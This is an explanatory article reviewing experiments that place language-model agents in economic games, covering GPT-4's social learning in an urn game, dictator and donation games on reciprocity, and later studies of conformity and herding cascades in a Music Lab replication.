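# Do language-model agents learn from others, hold stable social preferences and reward good reputations?

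## What is being tested, and how does a language model play a game?

Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have tested language models with the games that experimental economists use to study people. The player in these experiments is an LLM agent, a large language model like those behind ChatGPT that is given the rules of a game and must choose an action, usually many times. Its partners may be people, other LLM agents, or players who exist only in the researcher's description. Researchers vary the payoffs and what the agent is told about other players. They record whether it treats others' choices as evidence, gives weight to their earnings, and helps those who have been helpful. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for all three behaviors.

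These questions matter partly because companies now let agents allocate resources and settle disputes without a person approving each step, and such agents will increasingly deal with one another. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) treats the social skills involved as dual-use, meaning that agents can use them to cooperate or to exploit others.

The other reason comes from social science. Experiments with human subjects are slow and expensive, and if agents chose as people do, a researcher could run a thousand sessions overnight. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) discusses this possibility, but cautions that developers do not mainly optimise their models to behave like experimental subjects. Researchers therefore need to check whether agents choose as people do, both individually and in group averages.

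These two purposes set different standards. An agent that weighs evidence better than a student in a laboratory is useful to the company deploying it, but it is a poor substitute for the student in a scientist's experiment. Many papers have both purposes, so the same result can count as a success in one part of a paper and a failure in another.

### The behaviours

Social learning means changing one's belief or strategy because of what others believed, chose or earned. A visitor to an unfamiliar town does this when she passes an empty restaurant and chooses the full one next door. Experimenters measure it by giving each player a private signal, which is evidence only that player sees, such as the colour of a ball it drew from a hidden urn. The test is most informative when a player's signal favours a different answer from the one the other players chose.

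A social preference is a pattern of choice that gives weight to other players' payoffs as well as one's own. For example, someone might leave the last slice of cake for a flatmate. The weight can also be negative, as when a person gives up money to stop a rival getting ahead.

Direct reciprocity is helping those who helped you and withholding help from those who did not: you water your neighbour's plants because she watered yours. Indirect reciprocity runs through third parties. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, put it as "I help you and somebody else helps me", which leaves open why the somebody else should bother. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, spell out two answers with three people:

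- In upstream reciprocity, A helps B, and B then helps C. Having received help, one helps someone else. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* has an everyday case in people who hold a door for whoever is coming behind them.
- In downstream reciprocity, A helps B, and C then helps A. One helps a person because that person has helped others. van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, studied it in an online community whose members do each other free services: a member agrees to help a stranger whose profile shows a history of helping.

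Psychologists usually explain the upstream form by gratitude and the downstream form by reputation. In the upstream form, B only has to know what happened to B, but in the downstream form, C has to know what A did when C was not there. Downstream reciprocity therefore needs a public record, such as an image score that rises with each gift and falls with each refusal. It also needs an assessment norm, which is a rule for which acts earn a good reputation.

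These definitions describe patterns of choices and don't mention feelings, so a model's choices can fit them whether or not it has intentions. In the October 2024 revision of their paper, Leng and Yuan state that words like "reciprocity" are labels for statistical regularities in a model's output and imply no intentions behind it.

### The games

In a dictator game, one player decides both players' payoffs. The other has no move, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the choice. In the textbook version, the dictator divides a sum of money. Leng and Yuan instead have the dictator choose between two fixed outcomes. In one of their games, option B1 gives both players 400 points, while B2 gives the dictator 400 and the partner 750. A dictator who cares only about its own points has no reason to prefer either. Choosing B2 suggests concern for the partner or for the total, while choosing B1 suggests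 a dislike of unequal shares or of coming second. If B2 gave the dictator 375 points instead of 400, being generous would mean giving up 25 points.

The prisoner's dilemma makes retaliation possible again, at least when the game repeats. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. In the iterated version, the same pair plays repeatedly, and a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. The strength of this deterrent depends largely on the horizon, the number of rounds, which may be known, unknown or unlimited. If both players know which round is the last, defecting in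 that round can't lose them any future cooperation.

The standard game for studying indirect reciprocity is the donation game, which some papers call the Donor Game. A donor may pay a cost $c$ to give a recipient a benefit $b$, where $b > c$. Giving lowers the donor's payoff in that round by $c$ and keeping leaves it unchanged, so a player who considers only the current round gives nothing. But if everyone gives, a player who is donor once and recipient once gains $b - c$. When two players decide at the same time whether to donate to each other, the possible payoffs from highest to lowest are $b$, $b-c$, 0 and $-c$, which makes the game another prisoner's dilemma.

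Giving could be worthwhile because of its effect on later rounds. If a gift raises the donor's chance of receiving one later gift by $p$, it is worth making when $pb > c$. In Leng and Yuan's version for GPT-4, the recipient gets 4 Swiss francs and the donor pays between 1 and 4. At a cost of 1, a selfish donor should give if the gift raises its chance of receiving a later one by more than 25 percentage points. At a cost of 4, no increase is large enough.

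The two indirect forms also work differently in the donation game. In the model of *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026), an upstream reciprocator gives whenever its gratitude is high, which happens with probability $h$. A downstream reciprocator gives only to partners with a good image, and the upstream player has one with probability $g$. When they meet, the upstream player can expect $gb - hc$. Against a defector, who never gives, it can expect $-hc$, because its giving depends on what happened to it earlier and not on its partner. In a related model by Boyd and Richerson, which is the starting point for *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, players are arranged in a ring and each passes help to the next. A single defector eventually ends every chain of giving. Upstream reciprocity is therefore harder to explain by self-interest than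 downstream reciprocity.

### One trial

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To have the model play a game, a researcher describes the game in text and reads the model's move from the text that is generated.

Leng and Yuan begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, which asks the model to imagine being a participant in a lab experiment. In the 2024 revision, the prompt also mentions a $5 participation fee and an anonymous partner. The next message gives the options and their payoffs. If another player has already moved, it also gives that player's choice, such as A1 for Person A, and the points each person received from it. Leng and Yuan then ask the model to reason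 step by step and to put its reasons inside one pair of tags and its decision inside another. The decision must be only "B1" or "B2". A script extracts the decision and, in games with several rounds, writes the next message, which includes the outcome.

The agent remembers earlier rounds only because the script sends the conversation so far with each new message. Its winnings are only numbers in a prompt. Leng and Yuan tested whether these imaginary stakes made a difference by varying the stated value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000 and the agent's stated income from $17,000 to $216,056 a year.

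Several settings can change a model's output. One is temperature, which controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the program draws that token with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the program uses the model's own probabilities. At $T = 0.2$ a 60–40 preference between two tokens becomes roughly 88–12, and as $T$ approaches 0 the program picks the most likely token practically every time. A hundred runs of one prompt at temperature 0 therefore give nearly the same answer each time, and are not comparable to a sample of a hundred people. Variety has to come from the situations, as it does in the revised dictator game. Leng and Yuan set each of four payoffs at 0, 200, 400 or 600 points and drop the choices with identical options, which leaves 240 distinct choices.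 Five runs of each give 1,200 per model.

Step-by-step prompting means instructing the model to write out its reasons before giving its decision. The model generates each token based on the text before it, so the reasons can influence the decision only if they come first. Researchers can also analyse the written reasons, much as they analyse the comments that human subjects leave in a questionnaire.

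A chat model answers directly unless the prompt asks it to reason first, so a researcher can delete that instruction and compare the results. Developers train reasoning models, by contrast, to work through a problem at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Both versions of Leng and Yuan's paper test only chat models, all of which are now several generations old.

A persona is a description in the prompt of who the agent is or what it cares about. John Horton's 2023 experiments with GPT-3, which Leng and Yuan discuss, used lines such as "You only care about your own pay-off." Leng and Yuan wanted to see what they called the model's "factory settings", so their main experiments used neutral instructions with no persona and no worked examples. In a side test reported in the revision, they assigned personas modelled on the student subjects of a 2009 human experiment,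 including age, gender, field of study, record of charitable giving and stated strategy.

### Scripted partners, live groups, populations

The phrase "LLM agents playing a game" covers three arrangements, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

In a scripted set-up, there is only one model, and the researcher invents everything it reads about other players. The researcher can therefore keep the payoffs fixed and change only whether Person A was kind or unkind. This tests how the model reacts to the behaviour in the script, but not whether a group of such agents would ever produce the kindness it describes. A later section covers critics' other objections to scripts.

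In a live set-up, several agents, often copies of one model, each have their own conversation, and a program passes their decisions between them. An agent may then treat a neighbour's mistake as evidence. This makes cascades possible, in which players follow earlier players and an early lead grows whether or not it was deserved. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* uses a live set-up in which agents play repeated dilemmas on a network.

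Population studies add inheritance or selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents play the Donor Game over generations, and newcomers form their strategies after seeing those of successful predecessors. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* uses evolutionary game theory to examine whether cooperative or aggressive strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma would take over under competition. Which strategies survive matters more here than a model's first response. A mildly generous agent may do fine in a scripted test but lose out over generations to one that takes and never gives.

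### Two versions of one paper

Leng and Yuan posted their paper in December 2023 and revised it in February 2024 and, much more heavily, in October 2024. The October version has the same title but a largely different set of experiments.

| | GPT-4 version (first posted December 2023) | October 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four LLaMA models from Meta, two from Mistral |
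| Social learning | Four agents guess in turn which urn a ball came from | No test |
| Social preference | Five dictator games, and 17 games in which the partner moves first | Dictator game with 240 payoff combinations |
| Direct reciprocity | The games with a first-moving partner; returning part of a tripled gift | Dictator game after the partner has helped or harmed the agent |
| Upstream reciprocity | Passing part of a tripled gift to a third party | No test |
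| Downstream reciprocity | Ten agents, six rounds of donations, image scores | One agent reads how A treated B, then sets A's payoff |
| Temperature | 0, checked at 0.3 | 0.2, checked at 0.8 |

The GPT-4 version uses live agents in its urn and image-score experiments, but in its gift experiment the researchers randomly drew the amount each agent had received. The revision is scripted throughout, which gives it more breadth and control but removes all interaction between agents.

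Leng and Yuan also rebuilt the analysis of the agents' reasons. In the first version, GPT-4 summarised the five most common motives and sorted the answers among them. The revision uses a scheme called SUVA, for State, Understanding, Value and Action. The state is the prompt, and the action is the final choice. Another model, GPT-4o, labels each sentence of the reasoning as understanding, if it restates the task, or as a value such as fairness or self-interest. A regression then estimates how much mentioning each value changes the probability of a generous choice, with the game held constant. Leng and Yuan call these values "stated" because they may differ from any values that training has fixed in the model.

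A citation of "Leng and Yuan" can therefore refer to either of two sets of results. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* appeared two months after the revision but still cites Leng and Yuan for social learning and upstream reciprocity. The evidence on both subjects comes from the earlier version of their paper and from GPT-4 alone.

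## Does a single agent use other players' guesses as evidence?

Leng and Yuan tested social learning in GPT-4 with a guessing game that Çelen and Hyndman had designed for people (*Social Learning Through Endogenous Information Acquisition*, 2012). A computer picks one of two urns with equal probability and does not reveal which. In urn A, two-thirds of the balls are labelled A and one-third are labelled B. In urn B, the proportions are reversed. Four players take turns. Each draws a ball from the chosen urn, reads its label and guesses the urn. A correct guess earns 100 points and a wrong one earns nothing.

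Each player's ball is a private signal, but before guessing, a player can buy a link to any earlier player. The link shows the earlier player's guess and any guesses that player saw through its own links. Leng and Yuan set the price of a link at 0, 4 or 8 points and ran 100 games at each price, with GPT-4 playing all four seats.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a player draws an A ball. Such a ball is twice as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, so the odds on urn A are now 2 to 1. Every B ball that somebody else has drawn halves those odds, and every other A ball doubles them. If the players have drawn $n$ more A balls than B balls, then

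$$P(\text{urn A}) = \frac{2^n}{1+2^n}.$$

The first player knows only its own ball, so it should name that label, and it will be right two-thirds of the time. The others can therefore infer its ball from its guess. If the second player's ball contradicts that guess, $n = 0$ and both answers are equally likely to be right. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) follows a common convention that a player in this position goes with its own ball. The others can then infer the second player's ball from its guess as well.

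If a third player draws an A ball after two guesses of B, then $n = -1$ and urn A has only a one-third chance, so the player should guess B. It should also guess B if it draws a B ball, so later players can't infer its draw from its guess. The fourth player therefore faces the same problem as the third, and in a longer line everyone after that would copy too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines such runs in populations of agents.

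The third player's answer depends a little on how it thinks the second player acts when the evidence is tied. If second players always copied the first guess in a tie, the second guess would add no information and the third player would be back at even odds. As long as second players sometimes stick with their own ball, following the two guesses is the better choice.

### What GPT-4 did

When links were free, every agent linked to the player just before it and so saw all the earlier guesses. Leng and Yuan report how often agents then named their own ball. The table compares these rates with the chance that the ball's label was right, calculated from the formula above.

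| Seat | Earlier guesses that contradicted the agent's ball | Chance that the ball's label was right | GPT-4 kept to its ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | 100% |
| Third | 1 of 2 | 2/3 | 100% |
| Third | 2 of 2 | 1/3 | 43% |
| Fourth | 2 of 3 | 1/2 | 93% |
| Fourth | 3 of 3 | 1/3 or slightly less | 12% |

Leng and Yuan conclude that GPT-4 slightly overweights its own signals. Most of the time, though, sticking with its own ball does no harm in the table, because the 100% for second players and the 93% for fourth players come from ties, where either guess is equally good. The 43% of third players who stick with their own ball against two contrary guesses are clearly making a mistake, because this cuts their chance of being right from two-thirds to one-third.

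The 43% figure also rests on few observations. Two matching guesses followed by a contrary ball should occur in two-ninths of games, or about 22 of the 100. A similar calculation using GPT-4's own rates gives about 18 games for the last row. With about 22 observations, the true rate behind the 43% could plausibly be 25% or 60%.

An ideal player learns almost nothing from the third guess, because the third player would have copied the first two anyway. Yet GPT-4's rate of holding out fell from 43% to 12% (last row) when that guess was added. A player would behave this way if it treated each guess as revealing a separate ball, or if it simply counted how many players made each guess.

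It doesn't fit very well with the reasons GPT-4 gave. By Leng and Yuan's count, the fourth players most often cited probability weighting and Bayesian reasoning. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) objects that a model may write "Bayesian reasoning" because the phrase is common in the scientific texts it was trained on, regardless of what produced its choice.

People tended to follow guesses that contradicted their own ball. *Endogenous Network Formation in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Hyndman, 2006), the working paper for the human experiment, reports the choices of 36 students who always drew an informative ball. Second players who had bought a link and saw a contrary guess followed it 35 times and kept to their ball 21 times, whereas GPT-4 never followed one as second player. Third players who saw two contrary guesses followed them 20 times out of 26. Those guesses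 were weaker evidence than the ones GPT-4's third players saw, because a human second player had often just copied the first.

### Did GPT-4 outperform people?

Leng and Yuan report that GPT-4 earned about 70 points per game at all three prices, compared with about 60 for people. They say GPT-4 probably earned more because it bought links more strategically.

Part of the claim about links holds up, because GPT-4 in the second seat wasted less on them than people did. A second player should never pay for a link, because the most it can learn is that the odds are even. GPT-4 bought one 18% of the time at a price of 4 points and 8% of the time at a price of 8. Leng and Yuan compare this with a human rate of 33%. That figure matches the 121 links in 360 decisions that Çelen and Hyndman count over all prices from 0 to 20 points, so it is not the rate at 4 points. But people bought fewer links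 as the price rose, so their rate at 4 points was probably higher than 33%.

It is less clear that third players were wise to buy few links. In the human game, a player could look at one guess before deciding whether to pay for another. Çelen and Hyndman show that a third player with this option should buy a first link whenever it costs less than about 5.1 points and the second player has bought none. People in that position bought at least one link in 27 of 46 cases at prices of 4 points or less. GPT-4's third players linked to the second player only 21% of the time when a link cost 4 points. If they could also buy one link at a time, they mostly bought too few. If they had to choose all their links at once, GPT-4 was usually right to buy none, because two links would cost 8 points and bring in 7.4.

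Earnings are a poor measure of whether an agent uses other players' guesses, because even ideal use raises them only slightly. Leng and Yuan do not calculate expected earnings, but the rules are enough to do so. A player who ignores everybody and guesses from its own ball alone earns 66.7 points on average. With free links and ideal play, the first two players still earn 66.7, because nothing they can see improves their guesses. The third is right whenever at least two of the first three balls match the urn, which has a probability of 20/27, so it earns 74.1 on average. The fourth has the same chance of being right, so the average over the four seats is 70.4.

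Perfect social learning adds only 3.7 percentage points to average accuracy. A hundred games produce 400 guesses, which gives that average a standard error of about 2.4 points. Four players who ignored one another's guesses would still average 70 percent or more in about one in twelve runs of this size. The results by seat have the same weakness. Leng and Yuan take the higher accuracy of later players as a sign of social learning, but accuracy can be expected to rise by at most 7.4 points, and with 100 guesses per seat the standard error of the difference is over 6 points.

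At a price of 8 points per link, GPT-4 again scored about 70, and luck probably did contribute. Ideal players would buy no links and average 66.7, because even seeing every earlier ball would add only 7.4 points to a player's score, less than the price of one link.

The comparison with people is weaker still, because people earned about 60 points, and a one-line program that always named its own ball would also have outperformed them. Some of their losses had nothing to do with learning from others. In the working paper, 239 second players bought no link and so had only their own ball to go on, yet 25 of them guessed against it. Çelen and Hyndman also found that people's predictions often became less accurate when they bought links, and attribute this to conformity and to herding in the buying of links.

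The better evidence that GPT-4 learned from others is the pattern of choices in the table. An agent that ignored other players would follow its own ball 100% of the time in every row. GPT-4 did so when at most one guess went against its ball, but in most cases it switched when there were two or three guesses and all of them did. Small samples cannot explain a drop from 100% to 12%. GPT-4 therefore used other players' guesses as evidence, and did so roughly when it should have. The earnings don't show whether it did this better than people.

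### Do newer models still favour their own signals?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later experiments do not show one bias that all models share. A model may favour its own evidence or other people's depending on the task, and in some tasks it gives much more weight to other people's.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* is the closest successor to the urn game. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In its medical task, the agent is a clinician choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. It sees one symptom and the opinions of one to three colleagues. The symptom points to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and so does each opinion. These are the same probabilities as in the urn game, without the links. The signals are right 55% of the time in a legal task and 70% of the time in an investment task. The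 agent gives a decision and a confidence level.

A signal that is right with probability $q$ should move the log-odds of an answer by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The study estimated the weight the models gave to the signal, as a multiple of this amount. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a lower weight means the model responded too little to the signal.

| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers | Chose own signal when the evidence was tied |
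|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 40% |

The models gave their own signal more weight than an adviser's only in the investment task. In the medical task they underweighted all the evidence, and gave slightly less weight to their own symptom than to a colleague's opinion. The newer models also handled ties differently from GPT-4. GPT-4 went with its own ball in nearly every tie, whereas the newer models split 54 to 46 in the medical task, with large differences between models.

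GPT-4 answered wrongly when two opinions went against its own signal. The medical results pool this case with others in which the better answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, including some where the agent's own symptom supports that answer. Across the whole group, the nine models chose the likelier diagnosis 94% of the time. These newer models therefore stuck with their own signal against two opinions less often than GPT-4 did, unless such cases made up less than about a seventh of the group.

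The study interprets the legal result as a shift towards something like social pressure, in which a very uncertain model relies on the other players' guesses. The result may be too weak to support that interpretation. The three tasks differ in subject as well as in accuracy, so their wording could explain the result. The effect is also small when measured in percentage points of confidence. One adviser who is right 55% of the time should raise a model's confidence from 50% to 55%, and a weight of 1.55 raises it to about 58%. A tendency to round confidence upwards could produce that difference.

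Larger errors appear when a model has already given an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave the model an answer from a second, fictitious model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and let the first model choose again. In half the conditions the first model could see its original answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Hiding the original answer in this way is impossible with human subjects because they remember what they said.

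The main model tested, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted that answer, the rates rose to 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Seeing an answer labelled as its own made the model more likely to stick to it. With the answer hidden, contradiction lowered the model's confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreement raised it by about the right amount. For example, a model that is 75% sure and hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should drop to 56%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 27%.

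Even when an adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance on a two-way question, the model usually switched to that adviser's answer if its initial confidence was below 77%. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both tendencies. The reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its updating because they had no access to the necessary internal scores.

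An agent in the urn game sees the earlier guesses before it makes its own, so it resembles the models whose answer was hidden. If the comparison holds, newer models should follow others too readily in this game. But the agent's own evidence here is a ball with a stated accuracy, and a model may well defend that more firmly than a latitude it only half remembers.

Who gives the advice may matter too. The weights for human and AI advisers in the table are nearly identical, but *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. The medical, legal and investment prompts stated that all advisers were equally accurate, which may have reduced the effect of labelling them as human or AI.

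The strongest sign that models still favour their own signals comes from finance. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment in which 32 market professionals had traded an asset after seeing a private signal about its value and the history of earlier trades. They replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the game, the models followed their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Hansen and Lee call such decisions rational, but they also find that the models rely on their own signals too much, sometimes losing money by ignoring the information in earlier trades. When the prompt explained how to maximise profit, the models set their own signal aside in some cases where that was optimal, but they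 remained reluctant to follow the herd.

Even this preference depended on the colours used for the signal. The original experiment used neutral colours for good and bad news, and changing them to green for good and red for bad made little difference. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two, so that red meant a high value, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the prompt told them what each colour meant. The models in these three 2025 experiments all date from the first half of that year or earlier, so we don't yet know how the leading models of late 2026 would weigh a ball against two guesses.

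## What happens when many agents can see what earlier agents chose?

A player in the urn game sees at most three earlier guesses. On a website, people and programs often see a running total instead, such as a song's download count, and each choice adds to it. Suppose two equally good songs start with one recommendation each, and every newcomer recommends one of them with a probability equal to its current share. The first newcomer makes the count 2 to 1. The second then has a two-in-three chance of picking the leader, and if it does, the third has a three-in-four chance. After thousands of newcomers the shares barely move, and where they settle depends only on chance. In this simple model, a final split of 90–10 is as likely as one of 50–50. If newcomers pick the leader with a probability greater than its share, one song eventually gets almost all the recommendations.

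As a cascade like this continues, the count grows without becoming much more informative, because each newcomer who follows it adds a recommendation based on the count rather than on their own opinion. In the urn game, this loss of information begins with the third player, but with songs it can begin earlier. People can't judge a song without playing it, so a song that few people chose at first may get few listeners later, and the opinions others would have formed by listening are never recorded.

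Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this with people in 2006, in an online experiment called the Music Lab. They assigned participants to copies of a music site, called "worlds", that all offered the same 48 unknown songs. Some worlds showed download counts and others did not. According to *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but anything else could happen.

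### The Music Lab with language models

In October 2026, Farnoosh Hashemi and three colleagues rebuilt the experiment with LLM agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They produced 48 new songs with the music generator Suno, so the models were less likely to know from training which songs were popular. The agents received titles and lyrics but no audio. Each had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

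An agent first saw all 48 titles and chose exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each one. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate worlds, all starting from zero:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts and got the titles in random order.
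- Eight weak-influence worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts but still got the titles in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts and got the titles in order, with the most recommended song at the top.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Five of the models were reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The other eight were chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

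In this design, a low count could discourage agents from choosing a song's title, in which case they never read the lyrics. Agents who did choose it saw the count again while deciding whether to recommend the song, so a low count could also make a recommendation less likely.

### Measuring a cascade

A song's market share $p_w(i)$ is the fraction of all recommendations in world $w$ that go to song $i$. The independent world gives the share $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ that the song gets when agents see no counts. Divergence measures how far an influence world has moved away from those shares:

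$$D_w = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\ln\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

It is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song's count, because otherwise a song with no recommendations in the independent world could make the sum infinite.

Unpredictability compares the eight influence worlds with one another. It is the absolute difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

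$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|$$

For example, a market might have only two songs, with shares of 60% and 40% in the independent world. One influence world ends at 90–10 and another at 20–80. Divergence is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}$, or about 0.23, in the first and about 0.33 in the second. Each song's share differs by 70 percentage points between the two worlds, so $U = 0.7$. If both worlds had ended at 90–10, divergence would be 0.23 in each and unpredictability would be zero, because visible counts would have exaggerated the same favourite both times. Showing that early luck helped determine which song won therefore requires high unpredictability as well as high divergence.

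### How far the agents followed the counts

All 13 models moved away from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. Chat models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 nearly matched people under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

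The gap was smaller for unpredictability. Chat models were more than twice as unpredictable as people in both conditions, but reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

The raw values of $U$ look small because the average song has a share of only about 2%. With 48 songs, $U$ cannot exceed 2/48, or about 0.042, which it reaches when two worlds have no recommended songs in common. Chat models averaged 0.029 under strong influence. At that value, about 70% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs to match the results of another. The published averages imply about 37% for reasoning models. For two random halves of a chat model's independent world, the figure is about 7%.

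Hashemi and colleagues also looked directly for the first agents' influence by correlating songs' shares among the first 30 agents in a world with their shares among all later agents. The table shows this correlation next to the one between songs' shares in the influence worlds and their shares in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population | Weak influence: match with independent world | Weak influence: match with first 30 | Strong influence: match with independent world | Strong influence: match with first 30 |
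|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Reasoning models, mean | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Chat models, mean | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices almost perfectly, and the model's independent preferences hardly mattered. The human correlation of 0.316 is harder to interpret, because thirty people who each download some of the three or four songs they hear leave a noisy early record. That noise would lower the correlation even if later visitors paid attention to the record.

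Lowering the temperature of the chat models from 1.0 to 0.7 did not weaken the effect, as mean divergence under strong influence rose from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced mean divergence across all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Most of the effect therefore remained, but the reading limit accounts for part of it, as one would expect if unread songs drop out of the record.

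### Recovery from a bad start

Later visitors may correct a bad start if enough of them choose what they like themselves. Their choices should then increasingly resemble those in the independent world. Hashemi and colleagues tested this by splitting each world's sequence of recommendations in half and correlating the ranking of songs in each half with the independent ranking. For the second half, they counted only new recommendations.

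Among people, the correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among LLM agents it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still occur in longer sequences.

A change near zero also means different things for different models. GPT-5's worlds had stayed close to its independent choices, so there was little to correct. Gemma 3 4B had a lot to correct, and a weak early signal can't explain why its change was near zero, since its first 30 agents set a ranking that the other 690 copied.

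More capable models followed the counts less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other tasks. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of statistical significance. The correlation between index score and unpredictability relative to the independent world was about −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

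Capability is hard to separate from reasoning here, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the chat models averaged 11. The few models with overlapping scores give mixed evidence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 19, below the chat models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yet it diverged less than either under strong influence. GPT-5 nano, also a reasoning model with a score of 19, diverged more than at least one chat model. The 13 models do not include the leading models of late 2026, which should herd less on this task if the trend continues.

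### How firm is the comparison with people?

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark because the two experiments differed in much more than their participants. People listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to play, and downloaded the ones they wanted, whereas agents read generated lyrics, had to choose four songs, and made recommendations.

The last change may matter most, because people who download a song are mainly choosing for themselves, while the agents had to say whether they would recommend a song to others. A song's popularity is reasonable evidence of what others will like, so some of what counts as herding in the comparison may be a sensible response to the question the agents were asked.

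The ninefold figure also depends on the measure, because divergence rises steeply when a song with a very small independent share becomes a hit. A song that ends with 20% of recommendations adds 0.46 to the sum if its independent share was 2%, and 0.92 if it was 0.2%. The models had more songs with very small independent shares because, even without seeing counts, they concentrated on fewer songs than people did. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has everything, was 0.446 for the models' independent worlds and 0.187 for people's. Unpredictability does not use the independent shares, so its smaller gap between models and people is probably a better guide.

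Strong influence increased inequality less among the reasoning models than among people. It raised the Gini coefficient by 0.194 for the reasoning models, 0.311 for people and 0.443 for chat models.

List order makes the strong-influence results in particular harder to interpret. People tend to choose from the top of a list even when its order is random, whereas most of the models barely do. People may therefore be responding partly to position when they choose from a ranked list, which would make them look more like herd followers than they are. Other experiments with people suggest that position matters a great deal. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews one experiment in which ranking increased unpredictability more than social influence did, and another that found no effect of social influence. A theoretical analysis, *On the Optimality and Predictability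 of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), concludes that a market with visible popularity becomes entirely predictable if the site lists items by quality.

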